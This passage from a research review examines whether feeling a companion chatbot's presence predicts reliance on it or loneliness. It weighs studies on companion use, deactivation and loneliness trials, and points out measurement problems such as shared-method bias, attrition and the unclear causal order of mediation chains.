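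Hwang and colleagues used both scales and two measures of rapport to predict how engaged people were with the chatbot. Engagement was associated with expecting to feel restless or troubled without it. The coefficient for predicting engagement was 0.65 for the parasocial scale and 0.04 for mutual awareness, so among people who liked their chatbots equally, those who felt more noticed were not detectably more engaged. Feeling noticed could still matter if it makes people like the chatbot, an effect that adjusting for liking would hide.

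In the second part of the study, 110 of these people talked once a week for up to four weeks to a new chatbot, a plain version of GPT-4.1 with brief instructions to act as a companion. After one conversation, they felt about as much mutual awareness with it as with their own companion (a difference of 0.04 points on a seven-point scale), but their expected distress at losing it was 0.65 points lower. In the fourth week, awareness still did not differ, and expected distress was still 0.64 points lower.

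This is fairly good evidence that people can feel a chatbot's presence without coming to rely on it. People felt noticed by an unfamiliar chatbot almost at once, but after a month of weekly chats they did not expect to miss it as much as their own companion chatbots. They still had those companions, though, which may have made the new one easier to give up.

Other results suggest that people's ratings of the new chatbot didn't entirely reflect their experience with it. One part of the dependence questionnaire covers how much the chatbot dominates a person's thoughts and time. People scored the new chatbot only 0.13 points lower on this than their own companion, although they had talked to it just once and were unlikely to have spent much time thinking about it. People who rated their own companion highly also tended to rate the new chatbot highly, so some of their answers probably reflected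 a general attitude to chatbots or a habit of choosing high numbers.

### When one person answers both questionnaires

Shared-method bias is the distortion that arises when researchers measure two things in the same way, usually by asking the same person about both at the same time. Some people tend to agree with survey statements whatever they are. Others are in a good mood, are enthusiastic about chatbots in general or want their answers to seem consistent. Each of these can make scores for presence and reliance rise and fall together even if neither affects the other.

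If the same tendency accounts for a share *m* of the variation in both scales, then, leaving random error aside:

observed correlation = (1 − m) × true correlation + m

If the true correlation is 0.20 and a shared tendency accounts for a quarter of the variation in both measures, the observed correlation is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.40, so the bias doubles the true correlation.

Wang and colleagues checked for this with a common test, which measures how much of the variation in all the items a single factor can explain. One factor explained 48.95%, just under the conventional limit of 50%. This is weak reassurance, because a much smaller shared influence can double a correlation, as in the example above. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't rule out bias.

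Fröbel and colleagues asked people about their attitudes to the colour blue. These should have nothing to do with chatbots, so any correlation between the two suggests that people answer both sets of questions in the same habitual way, and researchers can subtract that effect. The main correlations hardly changed after this correction. This is a better test, but it would not detect the effect of enthusiasm for the chatbot itself, because people who love their companion have no particular reason to rate blue highly.

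People in Liu and colleagues' study may have been answering from one overall feeling. When the researchers split the dependence items into loss of control and emotional reliance, the two correlated at 0.9998 after allowing for random error. One would expect at least a few people to feel deeply understood by a chatbot and have no trouble putting it down, though it's possible that loss of control and emotional reliance go together this closely among companion users.

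Researchers can reduce the bias by measuring reliance without a survey, such as from usage records. Phang and colleagues found a link between calling ChatGPT a friend and seeking support in logged conversations. People's habits in answering surveys can't easily explain that link, but it doesn't involve presence or need.

### Users who have already left

Nearly all of these surveys recruited people who were still using a chatbot. A driver who found a voice chatbot very much like a passenger but never opened it again would not be in the data. Excluding people like her, who felt high presence but had low reliance, makes the correlation between presence and reliance look stronger than it is among everyone who has tried a chatbot, but excluding people who felt no presence and quit makes it look weaker. Without data on people who quit, it's hard to know which effect is larger.

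Dropouts also affect studies that follow people over time. Only 84 of Hwang and colleagues' 110 participants took part in the fourth week, and less engaged participants were more likely to leave. If those 84 had rated the new chatbot 4.5 throughout and the other 26 had rated it 2.5, the average would have risen from about 4.0 to 4.5 as the 26 left, even though nobody had changed their mind. This could explain some of the recovery in ratings that Hwang and colleagues found after the second week.

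### Which came first?

Liu and colleagues' model suggests a story in which people see a chatbot as humanlike, feel that it meets their needs and become dependent. Statistical mediation puts a number on the route through need satisfaction by multiplying its two links. The first link is the correlation between anthropomorphism and need satisfaction. The second is the association between need satisfaction and dependence among people who see the chatbot as equally humanlike:

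second link = (r₂₃ − r₁₂ × r₁₃) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 stand for the first, middle and last variables in the chain. The calculation needs only the three correlations between them, and a correlation is the same in both directions, so a researcher can run it with the variables in any order. The table shows the results for different orders using Liu and colleagues' correlations, which are 0.568 between anthropomorphism and need satisfaction, 0.561 between anthropomorphism and dependence, and 0.532 between need satisfaction and dependence.

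| Assumed causal order | First link | Second link | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism → need satisfaction → dependence | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Dependence → need satisfaction → anthropomorphism | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Need satisfaction → anthropomorphism → dependence | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

In the reverse model, dependent users feel that the chatbot meets their needs and so come to see it as humanlike. This model produces a slightly larger indirect effect than the original. All three versions reproduce the correlations exactly, so the data can't show which is right. General enthusiasm for the chatbot could also produce all three correlations, without anthropomorphism, need satisfaction or dependence affecting one another, if it correlated with them at about 0.77, 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. Liu and colleagues say that their survey can't establish which comes first.

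Hwang and colleagues' longer study doesn't show which feeling came first either. They ran a similar analysis separately in each of the four weeks, which shows only that the associations recur. When they reversed the two middle steps of their model, about half of the chains that had been significant remained so.

There are good reasons to think reliance could raise felt presence. A person who turns to a chatbot whenever they are upset builds up a shared history with it, and the chatbot may have more personal details to bring up. Someone who spends hours with a chatbot may also prefer to think of it as company rather than as a habit they can't break.

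*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that perceptions of chatbots changed with use. People who used ChatGPT for social and emotional conversations gave it the lowest empathy ratings of any group at the start, but their ratings rose by 57%, more than for any other chatbot. The study measured perceived empathy and use rather than social presence and reliance, but its result makes it plausible that reliance comes before presence. Fang and colleagues asked about trust and social attraction only at the end of their trial, so their results can't show whether these perceptions came before reliance or after it.

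In an experiment reported in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people scored an average of 2.66 on dependence on AI chatbots after repeated friendly chats and 2.61 after keeping a journal. This difference of 0.11 standard deviations could easily have been due to chance, and the experiment was too small to reliably detect differences much below 0.4 standard deviations. It also varied friendly conversation rather than presence itself.

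A better test would measure both presence and reliance in, say, January and June. Researchers could check whether presence in January predicts reliance in June among people who were equally reliant at the start. They could also check whether reliance in January predicts presence in June among people who initially felt the same level of presence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* covers one study that used this kind of analysis, but for adolescents' mental health problems and their dependence on AI.

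### How well does presence identify reliant users?

A presence score could be a useful warning sign even if presence doesn't cause reliance, depending on how strongly the two are correlated. The clearest figure available for companion users is Liu and colleagues' correlation of 0.56 between anthropomorphism, rather than presence, and a measure close to emotional reliance.

If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.56 means that about 36% of the people in the top tenth for anthropomorphism are also in the top tenth for dependence, compared with 10% by chance. Using high anthropomorphism scores to identify the most dependent users would therefore wrongly flag the other 64% and miss an equal number of the most dependent users. If shared-method bias has inflated the correlation from a true value of 0.30, the overlap would be only about 22%.

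A high presence score could therefore help researchers decide whom to question further, but it is a poor basis for calling any one user reliant. It would have wrongly flagged many people who tried the new chatbot in Hwang and colleagues' study, since they felt as noticed by it as by their own companion but expected to miss it less. Asking what happens when the chatbot is unavailable, or whether the person has tried and failed to cut down, measures reliance directly and takes no longer than asking whether the chatbot seems warm.

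## Do AI companions make people lonelier?

People tend to feel less lonely straight after talking to a companion chatbot. Experiments lasting two weeks or more have mostly found either no benefit or a small rise in loneliness, although one trial with severely lonely students found an improvement that lasted for months. The studies measured loneliness over different periods and compared chatbot users with different groups, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Social presence scores can predict increased loneliness from chatbot use only if chatbots make some people lonelier.

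### Lonely now or lonely in general

Most researchers measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale or a shortened version of it. In the full version, people rate how often they have 20 experiences, such as feeling left out or lacking companionship. Each answer scores from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80. Nearly all the items avoid the word "lonely", which some people are reluctant to apply to themselves. Studies of chatbots often use versions with eight or three items, and some use a single question about how isolated a person feels. A single question is easy to repeat, but one careless answer determines the whole score.

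The period a question covers also matters. A pleasant conversation may make someone feel less lonely within fifteen minutes, but it shouldn't change their answer to whether they *often* feel left out. A chatbot could even give someone an hour's relief every evening without making them less lonely in general, so at the end of the month they might report feeling left out as often as before.

### Relief after fifteen minutes

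The best-known evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, online workers spent 15 minutes either chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with the AI but believed it was human. Before and after, everyone answered a three-item UCLA loneliness scale about their current feelings, scored here out of 100.

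| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| AI presented as a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the companion worked about as well as a person and better than YouTube, but the groups are too small to support either comparison well. The companion and a person differed by only about a third of a point, with a margin of error, calculated from the published figures, of almost 7 points either way. The companion's lead over YouTube was 3.7 points, with a margin of nearly 5. That lead is fairly likely to reflect a real advantage, but it could also be due to chance.

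The comparison with doing nothing is clearer, but it exaggerates how much the chatbot helped. People in the do-nothing group had to sit for 15 minutes without any device or company, and they became lonelier. Their increase in loneliness accounts for about 40% of the 11.7-point gap between them and the people who used the companion.

In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group of 362 only reported how lonely they felt. The companion ran on GPT-4 and could remember earlier conversations. Users' loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it, and it dropped every day. After their sessions, users were also less lonely than the control group, and the difference was statistically significant on four of the seven days.

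But the relief doesn't seem to have accumulated. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, and it fell no faster among the chatbot users. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that both groups may have found the daily check-ins caring. The control group averaged between 33.1 and 37.1 on the three days whose figures the paper gives in its text. Chatbot users averaged 36.6 before their sessions, so they were starting out about as lonely as people with no chatbot.

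The chatbot's manner made a large difference to loneliness. In another experiment, with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues gave the same language model three sets of instructions. As a caring companion it lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, and as a formal assistant by 2.1. When it was limited to tasks such as arithmetic and grammar, it had no detectable effect. On a 100-point scale of feeling heard, participants gave the companion 71, the assistant 25 and the limited version 12. Feeling heard resembles the psychological involvement part of social presence, and in the researchers' analysis it explained more of the drop in loneliness than how competent the chatbot seemed.

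People who answer questions about loneliness just before talking to a friendly chatbot may guess that it is supposed to help. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran a version that asked about loneliness only after the chat, and they again found a benefit. But they asked only minutes after the conversation, and in the journal version of the research they described the benefit as a reduction in "momentary feelings of loneliness", according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

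### Two weeks with a stranger, a chatbot or a journal

To test whether daily relief from loneliness adds up, Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks (Li, 2025, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*). Some texted another first-year student, chosen at random. Others chatted with Sam, a chatbot designed to be a supportive friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The students filled in the UCLA scale before the experiment and again on day 15 (UBC Psychology, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*).

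Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness scores fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% for students who used the chatbot and for those who kept a journal. The chatbot, Sam, reduced negative mood on the day, as the short experiments would predict, but this did not make students less lonely over the two weeks.

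Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathetic replies can't explain the result. Li attributes it to the students having no chance to give anything back. The students expressed much less empathy to Sam than to a fellow student, and supporting someone else may help people feel that they matter. A fellow student can also introduce them to other people, for instance by suggesting a study group. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the students who texted a peer swapped contact details at the end.

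The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, points out that the human pairs had met briefly in person and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A chatbot that forgot them would be a poor friend. With around 100 students in each group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit of the chatbot over the journal.

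Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, and they lived among thousands of possible friends. Dunn thinks AI companions might be more valuable for isolated people, such as some elderly adults. The researchers also stress that the experiment does not show that chatbots make people lonelier, since the students who used Sam ended up no worse off than those who wrote one sentence a day.

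### A month of personal conversations

A much larger French trial did find harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The first group became both lonelier and, by an objective measure, more isolated. They also became less satisfied with their lives and reported more depressive feelings.

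This is the trial of 12,365 people that Fortune covered. Its size helps explain why smaller experiments did not find the same thing. If the groups were equal and nobody dropped out, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. Guingrich and Graziano's 21-day trial of 183 people would have needed a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations for the same chance in a simple comparison. Nearly every other experiment on the subject could miss a small, real rise in loneliness. The four-week voice trial by Fang and colleagues can't show whether chatbots make people lonelier, because everyone in it used one.

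The French trial assigned people at random, and its pre-analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), describes a representative sample of the population, which is unusual in this field. But that sample would include many people who had never wanted to confide in a chatbot, and asking them to do so every day might have reminded them of the people they weren't talking to. The result is therefore better evidence about people who start confiding in a chatbot on request than about people who sought out a companion.

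The most hopeful long trial had very different participants. Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo recruited 120 Chinese university students with severe loneliness (Hedrih, 2025, *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*). One group followed a detailed plan for using Replika, in which they regularly told the chatbot how they felt, had deep conversations with it and completed its psychological assessments. The other group had the usual campus support, including counselling services and mental health events. The two groups were about equally lonely at the start, but the Replika users were significantly less lonely after one, three and five months. They were also less socially anxious and more confident in social situations.

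Students selected for severe loneliness usually improve somewhat anyway, because some of them were lonelier than usual when the researchers chose them. Random assignment controls for this, but not for the students' expectations. They probably knew which group was trying the new treatment, and those who hoped it would work may have reported less loneliness. The Replika group also had a structured programme, while the others had services they could use or ignore. A structured programme without a chatbot might have helped as much.

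### Two weeks without AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers also checked for ChatGPT messages that participants had sent from other devices.

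About 84% of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than company, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. Only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection.

Two weeks without AI slightly reduced participants' loneliness relative to the control group. The difference between the groups' changes was a tenth of a standard deviation (β = −0.10), or about one point on the full UCLA Loneliness Scale if its standard deviation is 10. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to −0.19, so the effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

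Two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again, the difference was −0.16. This estimate is also imprecise and comes from a different analysis of the 442 people who answered the later survey, so the effect may not have grown. Participants who had given up AI for two weeks said they were still using it less, but the usage records that some of them shared didn't show a significant difference from the control group.

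Zhao and colleagues also found that people who gave up AI had more in-person interactions (0.18) and felt better supported (0.10). Daily surveys showed a growing gap between them and the other participants in time spent socializing, while their working hours did not change detectably. When asked how their social lives had changed, 42% described an improvement and another 42% little or no change. About 8% said they had turned to people for things they would normally have asked AI for, such as recipes or help with ideas for work.

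This suggests that AI can reduce human contact even when nobody treats it as a companion. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to cook a chicken instead of ringing their mother also misses hearing about her week. A presence score would not detect this kind of harm, because it can happen without the user feeling that the chatbot is present.

Stopping AI use reduced loneliness by about the same amount however long people had used it each day, so the problem is not simply the hours they spend on it. The reduction was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had become a bigger part of long-standing users' routines. These users may also have got out of the habit of asking other people.

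There are several reasons to treat the loneliness result with some caution:

- Participants knew that they had given up AI and may have expected a more sociable fortnight. They also earned an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 in the control group. However, their general emotional state didn't improve significantly, as it might have if they had merely been pleased with the money.
- By the end of the two weeks, 14% of the people who gave up AI had dropped out, compared with 26% of the control group. The researchers adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully recover what the missing people would have said.
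- Everyone who took part was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who relied on it most.

The trial doesn't show what would happen if users gave up their AI companions. They might see more of their friends, or they might lose their main source of comfort and feel lonelier, at least for a while.

### Following people for a year

The longest studies follow people who choose for themselves whether to use a companion, because no experiment has assigned people to use one for a year. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times, at four-month intervals. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all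 four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially, for example for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next. They also found that people whose social use had risen tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media that the two effects were small and similar in size. He cautioned against calling the pattern a spiral, because something else in people's lives could be causing both the isolation and the chatbot use.

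Folk and Dunn asked about break-ups, house moves and other major events that might explain the pattern. Break-ups tended to come before a fall in social connection but not before a rise in chatbot use, so they are unlikely to be the explanation. Less visible changes, such as a friendship that gradually fades, could still explain it.

The answer also depended on the measure. When Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. With a broader measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection. Scores on the broader measure change less from one survey to the next, leaving less change for chatbot use to predict, which may explain the difference. Alternatively, heavier use may make people feel more isolated for a while without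 weakening their relationships. Chance is also a serious possibility, since only one of the two measures showed an effect and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a second long study, looked more directly at human contact. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so at the follow-up too. At the follow-up, more intensive users spent less time with other people in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

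In Zhang and colleagues' estimates, reduced in-person contact accounts for only about a quarter of the small association between intensive use and lower well-being. The part of the association that runs through in-person contact is −0.02, and the part that doesn't is −0.06. The larger part was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it is zero. These figures don't support the abstract's claim that reduced contact mainly explains why sustained users had lower well-being.

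The year between the surveys also doesn't establish what came first, because Zhang and colleagues took the figures for chatbot use, human contact and well-being in this part of the analysis from the second survey. People who were already seeing less of their friends may have spent the free time on Character.AI.

### Lonely people are more likely to choose a companion

Surveys that compare users with one another at a single point in time are even harder to interpret, because people do not start using companions at random. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika and found them lonelier than typical students. Aalto University describes a study in which Replika users' Reddit posts contained more signs of loneliness and depression than those of comparison groups. In interviews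 for the same study, users often said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. A comparison group would need to match users on all of these circumstances before the difference could be good evidence of the chatbot's effect.

One explanation, which psychologists call *social compensation*, is that people who have little company look for it elsewhere. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* by surveying 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chat logs. The users' stated motives were a poor guide to what they did. Only 12% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their chatbot, and about 80% of the donated sessions included a request for emotional or social support.

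People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose, as the compensation hypothesis predicts. The difference was small, about three percentage points for each standard deviation of network size. Users who named companionship also had lower well-being than others (β = −0.48), especially if they used the chatbot intensively or told it a lot about themselves. Well-being was the average of six items, only one of which was loneliness, so the survey doesn't show how much lonelier these users were.

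Compensation could also mean that the chatbot makes up for missing friends. If so, a small social network should do less harm to the well-being of people who use chatbots for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of this, but they did find that more intensive chatbot use in general went with higher well-being, which doesn't fit the idea that time on a chatbot is harmful in itself.

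Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), researchers at MIT, also found little link between loneliness and time spent with chatbots. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, they gave the eight-item UCLA loneliness scale to 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Loneliness had almost no correlation with how often people used a chatbot (0.05) and only a slight one with how long their sessions lasted (0.10). After the researchers adjusted for personality, social network size and several other factors, session length no longer significantly predicted loneliness (β = 0.06). Neuroticism (0.36) and a small social network (0.32) were much stronger predictors. Problematic use of the chatbot also predicted loneliness, but less strongly (0.17).

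Adjusting for network size could hide any harm from losing touch with friends, but it probably made little difference here, because the correlation was already small before any adjustment. The survey also included only chatbot users, so it can't show whether users as a whole are lonelier than they would have been without chatbots.

Liu and colleagues then sorted the users into seven types. "Fulfilled dependent users", 18% of the sample, had long sessions and high problematic use but were less lonely than average. "Lonely moderate users", 14%, had similarly high problematic use and were among the loneliest. This suggests that reliance and loneliness are different things, but the types are unreliable because the groups overlapped heavily. The average score was −0.04 on a standard measure of how well people fit their assigned group, which runs from −1 to 1.

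### How a chatbot can both comfort and isolate

*Displacement* is the main explanation for how a comforting chatbot could leave people lonelier. Time with the chatbot may replace time with other people, or its help may remove a reason to contact them. In his dissertation, *When, why and for whom do social chatbots provide feelings*, Folk (2025) compares AI companions to junk food because they may satisfy an appetite for company that would otherwise lead people to seek out others.

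Whether a chatbot makes someone lonelier can depend on what it replaces. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chat lowers someone's loneliness by 6 points on a 100-point scale for two hours. Averaged over 16 waking hours, that is a drop of 6 × 2 ÷ 16, or 0.75 points. If the person would otherwise have phoned their sister, and the call would have left them 1 point less lonely all day, the chat leaves them 0.25 points lonelier than the call would have. If they had nobody to phone, the chat leaves them 0.75 points less lonely. A questionnaire given right after the chat would show the same 6-point drop in both cases.

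The answer also depends on the comparison group. De Freitas and colleagues found that a chatbot is better than sitting alone or filling in a survey, while Li and Dunn found that it is worse than a friendly stranger. Neither comparison shows how a chatbot affects ordinary life, where it might replace television one evening and a friend the next. The French trial and the deactivation experiment come closer because their participants could spend the rest of their day as they liked. Both suggest that people end up slightly lonelier with AI than without it.

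The hopeful reading is that companions provide real comfort, do little harm, and can help people who have no one to talk to late at night. Lu and Guo's results fit this reading, as does Maples and colleagues' finding that 3% of the Replika users in their study credited the chatbot with stopping suicidal thoughts. Companies might also be able to keep chatbots from replacing time with friends by designing them to encourage users to see their friends.

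Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a vicious circle in which lonely people are drawn to AI companions, see less of other people as a result and become lonelier still. It quotes Diyi Yang, who led the research on Character.AI, as saying that in many cases people feel lonelier when they engage with AI. The survey it describes found only that people who used the chatbot for companionship had lower well-being at one point in time, so it can't show that the chatbot was the cause.

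For adults in general, the evidence now favors the view that AI companions make people lonelier, mainly because of the French trial. This view is less convincing for the most isolated people, who have little human contact for a companion to displace. The survey of 404 companion users hints at this difference. Liu and colleagues found that longer sessions went with slightly more loneliness among people who were strongly drawn to someone close to them, but not among people who weren't. That result only just reached statistical significance. It should be tested in a trial that recruits both isolated and well-connected people and assigns some of each to use a companion for several months.

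## Does felt presence predict who becomes lonelier?

Nobody has shown that felt presence predicts who becomes lonelier. No published study appears to have measured social presence in users of AI companions and then tested whether it predicted later changes in their loneliness beyond what use and reliance already predict. The nearest studies measured related perceptions, such as how humanlike or supportive the chatbot seemed, and found weak or inconsistent links with loneliness.

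### What a test needs

Researchers would have to measure both presence and loneliness at the start, say in January, and loneliness again in June. Suppose that presence correlates with loneliness at 0.20 in January, and that January loneliness correlates with June loneliness at 0.80. Presence would then correlate with June loneliness at about 0.20 × 0.80, or 0.16, even if presence did not predict who became lonelier.

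The researchers would also have to measure use and reliance, because a presence score is only worth collecting if it adds to what those already reveal. The simplest model would be:

June loneliness = constant + a × January loneliness + b × hours of use + c × reliance + d × presence + error

If *d* were reliably above zero, people who felt more presence would tend to end up lonelier than others who started out equally lonely and used and relied on the chatbot equally. That wouldn't prove that presence made them lonelier.

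Two of the longer studies came fairly close to this design. Fang and colleagues predicted loneliness at the end of their four-week trial while adjusting for loneliness at the start, but they asked about perceptions of the chatbot only at the end. Hwang and colleagues asked companion users every week how much the new chatbot seemed to notice them, but measured the strength of the bond and attachment as outcomes, not loneliness.

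### Relief, displacement or reflection

Felt presence could plausibly lower loneliness, raise it, or have no effect on it. A chatbot that feels like company may relieve loneliness, as De Freitas and colleagues found after each daily session with the study's chatbot. If that relief lasted, people who felt more presence would become less lonely over time.

Presence might instead displace contact with other people. A user who feels accompanied at home may have less reason to go out, and be lonelier months later. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* (2026) examines displacement as a link between companion use and loneliness, but relies on users' own judgement that the chatbot has replaced offline contact. It also treats a companion as an app that takes up time and attention. The experiment in which people gave up AI assistants suggests that an app can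 do that without feeling like company, so displacement doesn't have to involve presence.

Third, presence may merely reflect existing loneliness. *Positive emotional responses to anthropomorphic virtual learning assistants among university students* (2026) argues that lonely people respond more strongly to humanlike cues, and so feel more presence. Presence and loneliness would then be correlated in a survey, but presence wouldn't predict any change in loneliness.

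| Account | What should happen to people who feel more presence, compared with others who started out equally lonely | What else researchers should see |
|---|---|---|
| Relief | They become less lonely | Loneliness falls after conversations, and the falls add up |
| Displacement | They become lonelier | Contact with people falls first |
| Reflection | No difference | Lonelier people feel more presence from the start |

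An older study of voice assistants shows why it matters so much how lonely people are at the start. In *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults* (Jones, Hanus and colleagues, 2021), 16 people aged 77 to 96 who lived alone used an Amazon Echo for eight weeks. To measure how socially each person treated the device, the researchers counted how often they said things like "Good morning" or "Alexa, I'm home" to it, rather than relying on a questionnaire. Average loneliness fell from 2.22 to 1.99 on a five-point scale in the first four weeks, and it fell most among people who greeted the device most.

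Greeting Alexa may have eased loneliness, but the people who were loneliest at the start also greeted it more, and the loneliest people tend to improve somewhat anyway. The model predicting the fall in loneliness adjusted for computer and app use but not for starting loneliness, so it can't show whether greeting Alexa reduced loneliness or just reflected how lonely people already were. The model also used six predictors for 16 people, and the study had no comparison group.

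Relief and displacement could also cancel out on average if presence helped isolated users and harmed well-connected ones. To account for this, researchers would need to measure how much human contact people had at the start of the study.

### A study of a fictional companion

A 2022 study by Kelly Merrill, Jihyun Kim and Chad Collins doesn't test whether felt presence predicts loneliness, although its title mentions AI companions, lonely individuals and the role of social presence. None of the participants used a companion or reported how lonely they were. In the study, which came out before ChatGPT, 106 students at an American university watched five and a half minutes of edited clips from the television series *Black Mirror*. In the edited story, a friend enrols a lonely woman called Martha in a programme that introduces her to an AI companion called Ash.

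All the students saw the same first three minutes, in which Martha types to Ash in a chatroom that shows his photograph. Then 60 of them saw her talk to him on a voice call, while the other 46 saw her meet him in person, in a body that looked human. The students rated Ash's social presence on eight adjective pairs from the Temple inventory, such as remote–immediate, and his warmth on five traits, such as polite and sensitive. They also rated how useful a companion like Ash would be to lonely people and how willing they would be to recommend one.

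Giving Ash a body made no detectable difference to how useful students thought he would be or how willing they were to recommend him. Among students who only heard his voice, those who felt more presence rated him higher on both usefulness (b = 0.54) and recommendation (b = 0.59). Presence didn't predict either rating among those who saw him in person. Warmth didn't significantly predict either rating, but it probably overlaps with presence, which would make their effects hard to separate in one model.

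Given how Merrill, Kim and Collins coded the two groups, the figure of 0.54 is more likely to be the difference between the slopes for the voice and the body than the increase in usefulness for each extra point of presence. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.07 to 1.01, so the result is very imprecise. The two clips also showed different scenes, which could have affected the ratings.

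The study is evidence about how students judge a product for other people. A student who thinks Ash would be good for someone like Martha could be wrong, and the raters were not necessarily lonely themselves. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) cites the study as showing that presence increases perceived usefulness and willingness to recommend companions to socially isolated people. This slightly overstates the result, because the researchers varied Ash's body, not how present he felt, and the link appeared only for the voice.

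### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either text with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and analysed the 155 who finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which covers satisfaction with friends, family and community.

On days 7, 14 and 21, participants also answered 22 items about how humanlike the chatbot was, including whether it was conscious, could feel pain and could plan. These items measure anthropomorphism, not social presence. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social interactions and close relationships (rank correlation 0.52).

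The 0.52 comes from a score that counts helpful and harmful effects alike, though Guingrich and Graziano suggest in the preprint's abstract that this finding may be cause for concern. When they took the direction of the effects into account, people who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their social lives, with correlations rising from 0.61 on day 7 to 0.71 on day 21.

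However, people may misjudge how a chatbot has affected their friendships, and anthropomorphism was not significantly related to the separate social health scale. Guingrich and Graziano had predicted that it would be related to changes in social health, but they tested average levels. Someone whose social health declined could have the same average as someone whose social health stayed constant.

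Participants who attributed mental states more strongly to the word games also said that the games had affected their social lives more (a correlation of 0.33). Seeing Wordle as conscious is unlikely to change anyone's friendships, so part of the correlation for Replika may be shared-method bias.

The trial offers some evidence against the idea that presence merely reflects loneliness. Loneliness on day 1 had almost no correlation with how humanlike people later found Replika (0.03), although with 78 people in the chatbot group the true figure could be from about −0.2 to 0.25. Wanting company, support or someone to talk to at that moment was a stronger predictor (0.40). Guingrich and Graziano also distinguish this desire from loneliness in the published abstract. Someone who has been lonely for years, for example, may have stopped looking for company.

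Replika doesn't seem to have satisfied users' desire for company. After one week, the chatbot group wanted company more than the word-game group did (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale). The gap was similar after two weeks but gone by day 21. If the chatbot took the place of other people by satisfying the desire for company, that desire should have fallen. But wanting company more could mean either that people felt readier to socialise or that they were missing company.

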